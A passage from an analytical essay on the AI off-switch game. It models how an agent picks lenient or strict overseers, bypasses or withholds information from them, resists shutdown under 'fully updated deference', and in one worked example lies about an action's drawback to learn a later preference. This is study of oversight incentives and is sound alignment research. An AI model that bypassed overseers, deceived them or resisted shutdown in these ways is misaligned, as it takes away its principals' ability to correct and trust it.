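The agent prefers a bar of about −0.2 when p = 0.6 and about −1.1 when p = 0.9. At a bar of −1.1, the overseer allows 98% of good actions and 54% of bad ones. This lenient overseer is worth 8.3 to the agent with p = 0.9, compared with 8 for acting at once. An overseer who sees the same scores but sets her bar at 0 judges about 84% of good actions and 84% of bad ones correctly, but she is worth only 7.4 to the same agent. It would bypass her if it could, and then nobody would stop any bad actions. If the agent's confidence is justified, a lenient overseer can therefore keep it under some oversight that it would otherwise avoid.

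If the confidence is mistaken, the principal is worse off. Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish between readers who want different news because their preferences differ and readers who want it because their prior beliefs differ. Giving people the news they want serves the first group well, but at least some of the second group are making systematic mistakes, and tailored news can lead them to make more wrong decisions. A value learner belongs in the second group because it differs from its principal only in its beliefs.

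Suen also argues that like-minded advice tends to reinforce the beliefs that led someone to seek it. For example, when the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being good, the lax overseer allows it 80% of the time, and her permission raises the agent's confidence to 75%. She gives this permission even for half of the bad actions. The strict overseer would stop every bad action, and her press would lower the agent's confidence to 43%. Suen finds that relying on like-minded advisers slows learning, and that the resulting bias can become permanent if information is costly.

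Even among fallible overseers, the agent does not always prefer the more lenient one. With a 0.6 chance of a good action, a strict overseer who blocked only a quarter of the good actions would be worth 4.5, and the agent would choose her over the lax one.

### When an optimist chooses a critic

The preference for a like-minded overseer also depends on the kind of mistakes she makes. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, compare sources that give false reports with sources that withhold true ones. The better source leans towards the chooser's prior belief when the bias produces false reports, and against it when the bias produces silence. The lax and strict overseers are examples of the false-report case, since the lax one sometimes allows a bad action and the strict one sometimes stops a good one.

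In the off-switch game, the agent's choice of overseer therefore depends on what happens when the overseer says nothing. Suppose a fault-finder recognises and reports 90% of bad actions and 60% of good ones, while an enthusiast reports 90% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. Neither ever gives a wrong answer, but both say nothing about the remaining actions. Suppose also that the agent is optimistic and gives a ±10 action a 60% chance of being good. If silence lets the action go ahead, the fault-finder is worth 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 and the enthusiast is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. The agent then chooses the fault-finder, because good actions go ahead anyway and it only needs someone to catch the bad ones. If silence stops the action, the enthusiast is worth 5.4 and the fault-finder 3.6. Engineers could therefore make fault-finders more attractive to the agent by letting silence count as permission, but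 then every action would go ahead if the overseer fell asleep.

Charness and colleagues tested whether people get this right. Their subjects knew how likely a hidden state was to be green or orange, and chose one of two computerised sources with opposite biases before guessing the colour. Subjects who consistently chose the source biased towards their prior belief were as common as those who chose optimally, even though choosing the better source improved guesses about seven times as much as choosing the worse one. The abstract task left little room for emotional attachment to a belief, and subjects often gave thoughtful but mistaken reasons for their rule. So a chooser who always picks a like-minded source may be following a bad rule of thumb rather than calculating the source's value.

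### An agent that wants approval

A pure approval seeker ranks overseers by E[π(U)], the chance that they will allow the action. In the original case, where the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, it ranks the rubber stamp first and the strict overseer last. The table compares the approval seeker's ranking with the value learner's for both priors.

| Overseer | Value at 0.6 | Chance of approval at 0.6 | Value at 0.4 | Chance of approval at 0.4 |
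|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Lax | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Perfect | 6 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Coin-flipper | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Strict | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.2 |

When the approval seeker believes the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, it ranks the perfect overseer only third, and at 0.4 it ranks her below the coin-flipper. This agent gains nothing from an overseer's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. It also has a reason to appoint a rubber stamp even when it believes the action will probably do harm, whereas a value learner would rather shut itself down in that case.

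An agent could also care about both an action's value to the principal and being allowed to act. Suppose it gains a bonus k, on top of that value, each time an overseer allows an action. It then chooses like a value learner that overrates every action by k. It ranks the perfect overseer first if k is below 10, because it still loses by carrying out a bad action. Above 10, it gains even from bad actions and ranks the rubber stamp first.

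A much smaller bonus can change the agent's choice between the lax and strict overseers. With a bonus of k, the lax overseer's lead is (μ + k)/2. If the chance of a good action is 0.4, μ is −2, so any bonus above 2 makes the agent choose the lax overseer when its principal would want the strict one.

### What the choice of a lax overseer reveals

If an agent knows how both overseers behave and chooses the lax one over the strict one when either choice would reduce its payoff equally, engineers can infer that μ + k is positive. They cannot tell how much of that sum comes from the agent's optimism about its action (μ) and how much from its preference for approval (k). For example, a value learner with a 0.6 chance of success and a pure approval seeker would both choose the lax overseer.

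Choosing the lax overseer reveals more about the agent if the perfect overseer was also available on the same terms. A value learner then has no reason to prefer the lax one, whatever it believes about the action. An agent that still chooses the lax one either wants approval or misjudges the overseers. If a rubber stamp was available too, misjudgement is the more likely explanation, because a pure approval seeker would have chosen the rubber stamp.

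Engineers can test whether an agent seeks approval by adding a rubber stamp to a pool that contains the lax overseer, and they do not need to know the agent's prior. A value learner with any doubt about the action stays with the lax overseer, who stops some harmful actions and no good ones, while a pure approval seeker moves to the rubber stamp. However, an agent with an approval bonus of 5, for example, also stays with the lax overseer, so the test detects only a strong preference for approval.

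To find a weaker bonus, engineers could offer the agent a series of less and less promising actions and watch when it switches from the lax overseer to the strict one. A value learner switches when μ falls below 0, and an agent with a bonus of 5 switches when μ falls below −5. This test requires the engineers to know what the agent believes about each action. Neither test works on an agent that is certain its action is good, because it ranks every overseer by the chance of approval even if it places no value on approval itself.

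The inference is harder still when overseers have their own aims. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a like-minded adviser, a better informed one with different aims, or both. Either adviser may misreport what he knows, and consulting both makes each harder to keep truthful. If both have small biases, she consults both. As the better informed adviser's bias grows, she first drops the like-minded adviser to keep the other honest, and later switches to the like-minded one alone. Her aims stay the same, so someone watching her appointments could easily mistake a change in an adviser's bias for a change in her aims.

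An agent might also choose a strict overseer to persuade a third party. In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) study a policy maker who favours a project but needs the approval of a sceptical parliament. If she only wants to make a good decision, her best adviser is one who shares her attitude to the project. But an endorsement from a more sceptical adviser is more persuasive to parliament, because he endorses fewer projects.

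In the model, the project is worth p + ε to the policy maker and m + ε to the decisive member of parliament. The adviser knows ε, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t, and he endorses the project if a + ε is at least zero, where a is his attitude. If p = 4, m = −4 and t = 10, an adviser who shares the policy maker's attitude (a = 4) endorses the project when ε is at least −4. The average ε after an endorsement is 3, which is too low to persuade parliament, so the project never goes ahead. An adviser with a = 2 endorses it when ε is at least −2, which raises the average to 4, and parliament approves the project. The policy maker's expected payoff is then 4.8, compared with 4.9 from her preferred adviser if she didn't need anyone's approval.

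An agent that needs its engineers' trust could face the same trade-off. Even an approval seeker may have a reason to choose a strict overseer if it expects the engineers to treat that choice as a sign of good intentions.

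## Is the most rational overseer also the most informative?

The most rational overseer is not always the most informative. An overseer's verdict determines whether the current action goes ahead, and the agent can also learn something from it about the principal that may help with later actions. Only the sign of U matters for the current action, and a perfectly rational overseer always gets the sign right. The size of U can also matter for later actions, but her verdict doesn't show it, because she allows an action worth 1 as readily as one worth 9.

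A noisy overseer treats those two actions differently. If she follows the logistic policy with β = 5, she allows the first 55% of the time and the second 86% of the time. When she presses the switch, the agent can infer that the action was probably the less valuable one. Her mistakes are informative because she makes more of them when allowing and stopping an action are close in value. So although an agent facing a single decision prefers the less noisy of two logistic overseers, it may learn more from the noisier one.

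### First the sign, then the size

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* with a simulated program that learns to recommend restaurants. The program shows a "teacher" two restaurants, and the teacher says which is better. Each restaurant has scores for cleanliness and spiciness and a mark for whether it suits vegans. The program must infer how much each feature counts in the teachers' shared utility function.

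The 21 teachers had noise levels from β = 0.25 up to pure chance. (The paper's β measures rationality and runs from 0 to 4, so β here is 1 divided by the paper's.) In each of 100 runs, the program asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. It learned the weights more accurately by picking the teacher whose next answer offered the largest expected improvement in its beliefs than by always asking the most rational teacher. This rule also beat picking teachers at random and always asking the teacher with β = 1.

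The program began with the more rational teachers and moved to noisier ones as it learned. Early on, it often could not rank two restaurants, and a careful teacher's answer could supply the order. Once the order was fairly certain, the program could predict a careful teacher's answer, so asking her added little information. A noisier teacher's mistakes could still show how large the difference was. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best teacher for a normally distributed belief. A more rational teacher is more informative if the belief is centred on zero or very broad, and a noisier one can be more informative if the belief is narrow and lies clearly on one side of zero.

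The earlier ±10 action is an extreme case of the agent not knowing whether an action's value is positive or negative. Learning the sign also tells the agent the exact value, so the perfect overseer is the most informative as well as the most reliable.

Kinds of irrationality other than noise can also help. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight flaws, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and measured how well a program that knew each person's flaw could infer their goals from their behaviour. In a set of small random decision problems, seven of the eight flaws had at least one setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

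In one example, a driver merges into a lane between two other cars. A far-sighted driver merges in much the same way however much she cares about speed, so the program learned almost nothing from watching her about which of four speed preferences she had. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake the car in front. Watching drivers with the shortest planning horizon removed about half of the program's uncertainty.

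Chan and colleagues also prove a result that fits the off-switch game almost exactly. A person chooses between an option worth θ, a positive whole number, and an option worth 0. A rational person always takes the first option, so her behaviour gives no information about θ. A logistic person takes it with a probability that differs for each θ, so anyone who knew that probability and her noise level could work out θ exactly.

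However, an agent sees only individual verdicts, not the probability itself. Each verdict has only two possible outcomes, so the agent might need a great many of them. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a conference recommender must learn how much more relevant a student finds papers on applications than papers on benchmarks. Benchmark papers are worth 5, and the best conference depends on whether application papers are worth 6 or 8. The careful professor would prefer the application paper either way. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the recommender may therefore learn more from the noisy professor, with a β of 100.

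The noisy professor's answers depend only slightly on the size of the gap. By the logistic formula, he prefers the application paper 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3 and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. The program would need about 40,000 answers to distinguish that difference clearly from chance, and each run lasted only 1,000 steps. Noise is most informative when it is roughly as large as the differences the agent wants to measure. A professor with a β of 2 would therefore be far more useful, since he would prefer the application paper 82% of the time if the gap is 3 and 62% of the time if it is 1.

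The agent also needs to know how noisy the person's choices are. Logistic choices depend only on the ratio U/β, so the agent can't tell from the choices alone whether a careful person faced a close call or a careless person faced a clear one.

### Adviser or overseer?

Suppose U is equally likely to be 1 or 9, and a later action will be worth U − 5 to the principal. The current action is good in either case. The later action is worth −4 or +4, so its expected value is zero without further information. The agent will have to decide on the later action without an overseer.

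A perfect overseer allows the current action, which is worth 5 on average, and teaches the agent nothing. An overseer with β = 5 allows it 55% of the time if U is 1 and 86% of the time if U is 9. If she allows it, the agent takes the later action as well, and if she presses the switch, the agent leaves the later action alone. The information is worth

½ × 0.858 × 4 − ½ × 0.550 × 4 ≈ 0.62

But if she holds the switch, she also blocks good actions by mistake, and the expected loss is

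½ × 0.450 × 1 + ½ × 0.142 × 9 ≈ 0.86

The agent therefore prefers to have the perfect overseer hold the switch and to ask the noisy person only for advice. That arrangement is worth 5.62. If the agent can learn only from whoever holds the switch, it chooses the perfect overseer, because that choice is worth 5 and choosing the noisy one is worth 4.75. With two later actions of the same kind, the information is worth twice as much, 1.23, and the agent gives the switch to the noisy person instead.

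A less noisy overseer can win the switch even with a single later action.

| Noise level β | Information for one later action | Loss from blocked actions | Lead over the perfect overseer, one later action | Lead, two later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.86 | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.54 | −1.17 | −0.79 |
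| coin toss | 0 | 2.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |

The agent is therefore guaranteed to prefer a perfect overseer only when nothing later depends on what it learns. In this example, the principal loses a few good actions so that the agent can learn. More worryingly, if U were −1 or −9 and the later action were worth U + 5, every number in the table would stay the same, but the losses would come from harmful actions that the noisy overseer let through. A value learner could choose an overseer because her mistakes are informative, even though some of them permit harm.

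Letting the agent ask the perfect overseer a better question would remove this incentive. If it could ask her about the later action directly, she would tell it whether U − 5 is positive, and the answer would be worth 2. A single verdict from any noisy overseer in the table is worth less than half as much, and ten independent verdicts from the person with β = 5 would be worth only about 1.48. Noise helps here because the agent can't choose its question. Barnett and colleagues likewise drew their questions at random, to study the choice of teacher on its own, and they note that programs could combine choosing a teacher with existing methods for choosing questions.

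Chan and colleagues raise a related objection to their own work. If people were rational and the agent only had to repeat choices it had seen them make, it could copy them without learning what they value. It needs to know the size of U in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

### Why hand over the switch at all?

An agent that wants information could consult the overseer instead of deferring to her. Doing so provably never lowers its expected payoff.

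Let a be the chance that the overseer allows the action, A the action's average value when she allows it, and P its average value when she presses the switch. Deferring is worth aA, since a press yields 0. An agent that consults her acts only if the verdict leaves it expecting a benefit, so consulting is worth

a max(A, 0) + (1 − a) max(P, 0)

The first term is at least aA and the second is at least 0, so consulting is worth at least as much as deferring. Leaving aside verdicts that never occur, consulting and deferring are worth the same only if A is zero or more and P is zero or less, which means the agent would be willing to follow every verdict it might hear.

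The five overseers of the ±10 action show how much this depends on the agent's confidence.

| Overseer | Obeyed, 60% chance of a good action | Consulted, 60% | Obeyed, 90% | Consulted, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Lax | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Strict | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Rubber stamp | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Coin-flipper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At 60%, the agent would overrule only the coin-flipper, who is worth 2 as an adviser and 1 as an overseer. At 90%, it would also overrule the strict overseer, because most of the actions she stops are good. The agent would give up as much as 3.5 to make her an adviser instead of an overseer.

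With one verdict and one action, as in the original game, hearing the overseer's verdict before choosing what to do gives the agent only one new plan, which is to do the opposite of what she decides. It could already follow her verdict, act regardless, or shut down regardless. The new plan is best only if she tends to stop good actions and allow bad ones. Otherwise, an agent that can bypass her before she speaks does just as well as one that hears her first.

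If engineers block the bypass but let the agent treat the verdict as advice, the agent can still act without the overseer's approval. It would ask every time, then ignore the answer in exactly the cases where it would otherwise have acted without asking.

When the agent has later actions to consider, consulting can be worth more than any of the original moves. In the example where U is 1 or 9, consulting the person with β = 5 is worth 5.62, compared with 4.75 for deferring to her and 5 for acting without hearing from her.

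Other sources of information have a similar effect, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned. Under the strict overseer, the ±10 agent expects a utility of 3 from deferring. If it could disable the switch and find out for itself whether the action was good, it would expect 6, minus any utility lost by investigating. It would therefore disable the switch and investigate unless that loss exceeded 3. Under a perfect overseer, it would gain nothing by investigating, so even a small loss would lead it to leave the switch alone.

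### Orders from a fallible person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the same choice over a long series of orders. At each step a person gives a robot an order, and the robot can follow it or do something else. The person knows her own preferences, but the robot can learn them only from her orders. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that updates its beliefs about her preferences after every order and then takes the action that looks best for her on average.

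In expectation, the second robot never does worse than the first. If the person is perfectly rational, both robots behave identically, because any preferences that could explain all her orders so far also make her latest order the best one. If she is not, the second robot eventually does better, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

How much the robot gains from independence depends on how noisy the person's orders are. In the paper's simulations, the robot chose among ten actions and the standard person had a β of 2. Over time, the robot gained more from its independence and obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best. With noisier people, it learned more slowly but gained more in the end, since they gave more bad orders for it to correct. A noisy person may be a useful teacher for the robot, but as it learns from her, it has less reason to obey her mistaken orders.

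All of this assumes that the robot has a good model of what people can want. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, but they still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

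The paper proposes a test for the dangerous case. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders it has heard should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, unless no preferences in its model could explain that order. So the robot obeys at first and checks, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its first. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot that did this for ten orders did better than one without the test when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. The paper recommends that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

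### Fully updated deference

The test works only if the robot's errors show up in its disagreements with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that uncertainty about human preferences won't make a highly capable AI accept shutdown. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the fullest version of the argument.

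In its example, an AI believes that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the second or third must be right. It could then aim for a compromise between those two, or shut down and let people pursue the right one themselves. People would be less skilful than the AI but wouldn't have to guess, so shutting down is better if the compromise would be poor enough.

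But the AI could refuse to shut down, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one with its full ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the compromise is worth 5, shutting down is worth 6 because people will do a decent job, and pursuing the right function is worth 10. If the AI can find out which function is right with probability q, and otherwise falls back on the compromise, refusing to shut down is worth 5 + 5q. Refusing is therefore better than shutting down whenever q exceeds 20%.

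Arbital argues against the obvious remedy of making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from people. That belief would undermine the case for shutting down, which depends on people behaving differently according to which function is right. If they do, the AI can learn by watching them. And if it came to believe that no evidence could resolve its remaining doubt, it would average over the possibilities and behave as though it had a fixed goal. A capable enough AI would also foresee this, and if it expected to resist shutdown after it had learned enough, it would already have a reason to resist now.

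*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. People argue that it should let them shut it down, since they will at least use the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It cared about getting the colour right but was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

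The post also reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's inventors. Russell still expected the AI to let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, and stressed that its beliefs would start from a weak prior and converge gradually. He also thought the criticism undervalued the step from writing down human values to writing down a method for learning them. Someone who can't calculate the square root of an enormous number in their head has made real progress if they can write down a correct procedure for finding it.

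Yudkowsky agreed that a method for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he answered that if the method leads to the wrong values, the AI will pursue those, and having learned them from people won't make it accept correction. If the method is perfect, the AI will do what people want, but it still won't have a reason to let them shut it down.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the prior. If the AI's prior gives some probability to what people want, and it learns well, its refusal to shut down could be in their interest. If the prior rules out the truth, further learning makes the AI more confident in something false, and it resists shutdown in exactly the cases where people wanted a switch. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts that uncertainty about utility matters only while there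 is something left to learn, but doesn't find the problem of fully updated deference very compelling and rejects reward uncertainty as a solution to alignment for other reasons.

The off-switch game contains a milder version of the problem, which doesn't require a bad prior or a highly capable AI. Under the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved, an agent that consults enough people to halve σ, while μ stays the same, will then tolerate only a quarter as much noise in an overseer. Barnett and colleagues found that a learner that becomes surer of its beliefs can learn more from noisier teachers. So as the agent learns, it may seek advice from noisier people while obeying only those who are less and less noisy.

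## Would the agent make its overseer better informed or less informed?

An agent that cannot replace its overseer may still be able to change how well she decides. It could let her practise on past cases, show her more of what it knows, or withhold some of it. A value learner does whichever it expects to help the principal most, which is usually to inform the overseer but sometimes to withhold information from her. Better information can also make the agent less willing to wait for her, even when it raises the expected payoff.

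### Training the overseer

Suppose an overseer follows the logistic policy and the agent can lower her noise level β by training her. Every reduction makes deferring to her more valuable, for the same reason that the agent prefers the less noisy of two logistic overseers. But the agent gains only if it will defer to her afterwards. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 1, β must fall below 0.625 for the agent to defer, by the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved.

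| Noise level β | Value of deferring | Agent's payoff if it can bypass her |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 0.625 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training that takes the overseer from 2 to 1 is worth nothing to the agent, because it would bypass her either way. Taking her from 2 to 0.5 is worth only 0.03. If engineers make the switch impossible to bypass, the same training is worth 0.24, because the agent then has to accept her decisions. So a secure switch can give an agent a reason to improve a poor overseer whom it would otherwise bypass.

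The value to the agent of training its overseer also depends on which mistakes the training removes. For the ±10 action with a 0.6 chance of being good, reducing the share of good actions she stops by ten percentage points is worth 0.6, and reducing the share of bad actions she allows by the same amount is worth 0.4. An optimistic agent with time for only one lesson would therefore teach her to stop fewer good actions, which an onlooker could easily mistake for lobbying.

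How much an overseer's training can achieve depends on why she makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* compares two kinds of imperfect judgement. In the first, random noise affects every comparison she makes, and an agent that is certain of her utility never defers. In the second, she cannot tell apart two options whose values differ by less than some limit, but she ranks all other pairs correctly. An agent that is certain of her utility then loses nothing by deferring, unless the two options are that close. Training her to notice smaller differences can only prevent mistakes that each lose less value than the limit, so this agent has little reason to train her.

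Better judgement is also of limited use if the agent misreads it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. Only one placement of the next block is right for the shape she wants, while that placement and one alternative are equally good for the other shape. The robot assumes that she places blocks as if she were working alone. If it initially assigns probability b to the shape she wants, her correct placement can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational she is. Starting from 0.3, the robot reaches only 0.46 and goes on to build the wrong shape. A robot that expects her to choose informative placements avoids this problem.

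### What "better informed" means

A perfectly rational overseer can still know very little. She allows an action if its expected value, given what she knows, is zero or more.

The usual way to compare how much two people know comes from the statistician David Blackwell. One source of information is more informative than another if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding noise or removing detail. For example, a full version number is more informative than its first digit, because anyone can delete the remaining digits. Many pairs of sources can't be ranked, because neither can be used to imitate the other. When two sources can be ranked, a person deciding alone never expects to do worse with the more informative one.

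*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to the off-switch game. The human and the agent each see part of the situation. As in the original game, they share one payoff, the human is rational, and asking her does not reduce the payoff. The paper looks for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

Better information never lowers that highest payoff, provided the comparison does not use noise that mixes the two players' information. Garber and colleagues derive this result from a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya. To see why the condition matters, suppose each player sees one of two coins, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match. The best the players can do is average 0.75. If the human instead learns only whether the coins match, and the agent learns nothing, they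 know less between them but can average 1, because the human knows whether the action is worth taking.

### A rational overseer who lacks a fact

The paper's main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

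| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the overseer has to judge the code without knowing its type. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she presses the off switch. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she lets it run. The expected payoff is 1.

For legacy code, both of those decisions are wrong, because she stops it on the system where it would have worked and allows it on the one where it fails. Running legacy code at once is worth 1 on average, while deferring is worth −0.5. The best policy is therefore to run legacy code without asking and to defer only when the code is modern, which gives an expected payoff of 7/4. This agent bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goal. The original theorem does not rule that out, because it assumes that she knows everything the agent knows.

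If the agent told her the type of code, she would decide correctly in all four cases, the payoff would rise to 2, and the agent would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting is an optimal policy. They also prove that never waiting is an optimal policy if instead the human can tell the agent everything she has observed.

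This guarantee does not hold for partial information. In a variant of the game, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. She allows the code on 2.0 and stops it on either kind of version 1. The agent does best by always waiting for her decision, and the payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she still stops the code on 1.0 but allows it on 1.1, because running B there would gain more than running A would lose. Both decisions are wrong for code A, so the agent runs A without asking and waits only when it has B. The payoff rises to 4/3, and the agent waits half as often.

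The average payoff also doesn't show how often harmful code runs. No harmful code ran when she saw only the first digit, but once she sees the whole number, the agent runs code A on version 1.1 in one case out of six, at a loss of 2. A principal who cared mainly about avoiding harm might prefer the worse-informed overseer. Alternatively, a rule that made the agent always wait would still let her use the full version number, for a payoff of 7/6.

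Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less. In another example from Garber and colleagues, a programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and an assistant sees how many bugs her code has. If the assistant can tell "few", "some" and "many" apart, it waits for her decision in the first two cases. If it can only tell "few" from "more than a few", it waits only when there are few, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

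Even a channel from the agent to the human can reduce waiting if the channel is too narrow. One example in the paper has an agent with three possible observations. With no messages it always waits. With two messages it can describe the two cases where the human's judgement matters most, and it acts alone in the third, which can be almost all the time. With three messages it can tell her everything and always waits again. (As printed, the payoffs leave a tie in the two-message case with a policy of always waiting, but slightly raising one of them breaks the tie.)

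### An overseer who ignores why the agent waited

In the file-deletion game, the human does well partly because she infers from the agent's waiting that the code must be modern. Garber and colleagues also study a human who draws no such conclusion, and for whom more information can do harm. They consider this human more realistic because people in experiments who cannot coordinate beforehand tend to reason only a step or two ahead.

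| What the human may see | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the overseer can see the number, she allows the action only when the number is 1, because the action is worth −0.5 on average when it is 2. The agent always waits, and the payoff is 1/3. Suppose instead that she can see only whether the number is 3. When it is not, the action is worth +0.25 on average, so she allows it. The agent now waits when it sees A and shuts itself down when it sees B, and the payoff is 1/2. A value learner would therefore choose to let her see only whether the number is 3.

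The whole loss occurs because she doesn't reason about the request. If she understood that the agent asks only when it has seen A, she would allow the action at 1 and 2, and the payoff would be 1/2 whether or not she could tell those numbers apart. If the agent could tell her what it had seen, the payoff would be 2/3 and it would always wait. So the agent would have no reason to keep her ignorant if she learned to interpret its requests, or if it gave its reasons with each one.

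### Three reasons to withhold information

A helpful agent might actively take information away from its overseer, not just decline to provide it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call this "observation interference" in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An agent interferes when it picks an action that gives the human a less informative view, although another action with the same effects would have given her a more informative one. The agent in their models shares the human's goals completely, but they find three reasons why it might still interfere.

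An agent may hide information from its overseer to pass on what it knows. Suppose a user lists the available versions of a software package, and only the agent knows which of them will work with her other software. If the agent cannot talk to her, its best move is to hide the versions that will not work. This removes true facts from her screen, but if she knows the agent's rule, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal policy never leaves her worse informed, counting what she can infer from knowing the policy. They also prove that a free and unlimited channel to her removes the need to hide anything, but they doubt that such a channel often exists, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

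Emmons and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the downside of hiding options. A simulated person chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. She sees only the first number of each product, and the agent sees the second number of some of them. The agent can hide up to four products before she chooses. The researchers did 30,000 trials for each setting, with her noise level β ranging from 0.01 to 100. When her choices were very noisy, the agent did best by hiding all but one product, which amounts to choosing for her. As she became more careful, hiding products also wasted what she knew about them, so the agent had to weigh that loss against the benefit of narrowing her choice.

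The game's rules are simple enough that the payoffs at the two extremes can be calculated exactly, here for an agent that knows the second number of two products.

| Products hidden | Person who chooses at random | Person who never errs on what she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

In the experiment, the more private knowledge an agent had, the more products it had reason to hide. An agent with none gained nothing by hiding them. If the agent knows the second number of all five products and the person never errs on what she sees, its best choice is to hide two or three, which gives a payoff of 1.42. Hiding products is an imperfect substitute for telling her the numbers, which would give a payoff of 1.48.

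The agent may also interfere to learn a person's preferences. In the paper's example, a person is choosing between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors. The agent will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips on her behalf, and it does not know which she prefers. It therefore makes one of the two computers look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The right machine is worth 1 now and 10 later. If the agent considers both preferences equally likely, the disguise lowers the expected value of the current choice by about 0.5 and raises that of the later choice by 5. The agent would have no reason to disguise the computer if she could tell it her preference, but a channel that only let the agent send messages to her would not help.

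An agent facing an off switch could use the same trick. Take the earlier case where U is 1 or 9 and a later action will be worth U − 5. A perfect overseer sees the true value and always allows the current action, so the agent learns nothing from her decision. If the agent falsely reports a drawback that lowers the current action's value by 5, she allows it only when U is 9. Half of the time the agent loses an action worth 1, but it always learns whether to take the later one, and its expected payoff rises from 5 to 6.5. Asking honestly about the later action would raise the payoff to 7, so an agent with a good way to ask would not need to mislead her. If it can't ask, even a value learner has a reason to lie about what it is about to do.

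The last of the three reasons is that less information can make a noisy person's decision easier. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, equally often. A manual gives the exact values. A short summary says only which setting is better, so she expects it to be worth 4. If she follows the logistic policy with β = 1, she does better with the summary:

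manual: ½ × 7/(1 + e⁻⁷) + ½ × 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 3.93

With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when she sees that only 1 is at stake, and almost never when she sees that 7 is at stake. With the summary, she picks the wrong setting just under 2% of the time in either case. The summary helps because she can't tell from it when a choice hardly matters, so she takes care over all of them.

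| Noise level β | Payoff with manual | Payoff with summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.94 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 3.08 | 2.76 |

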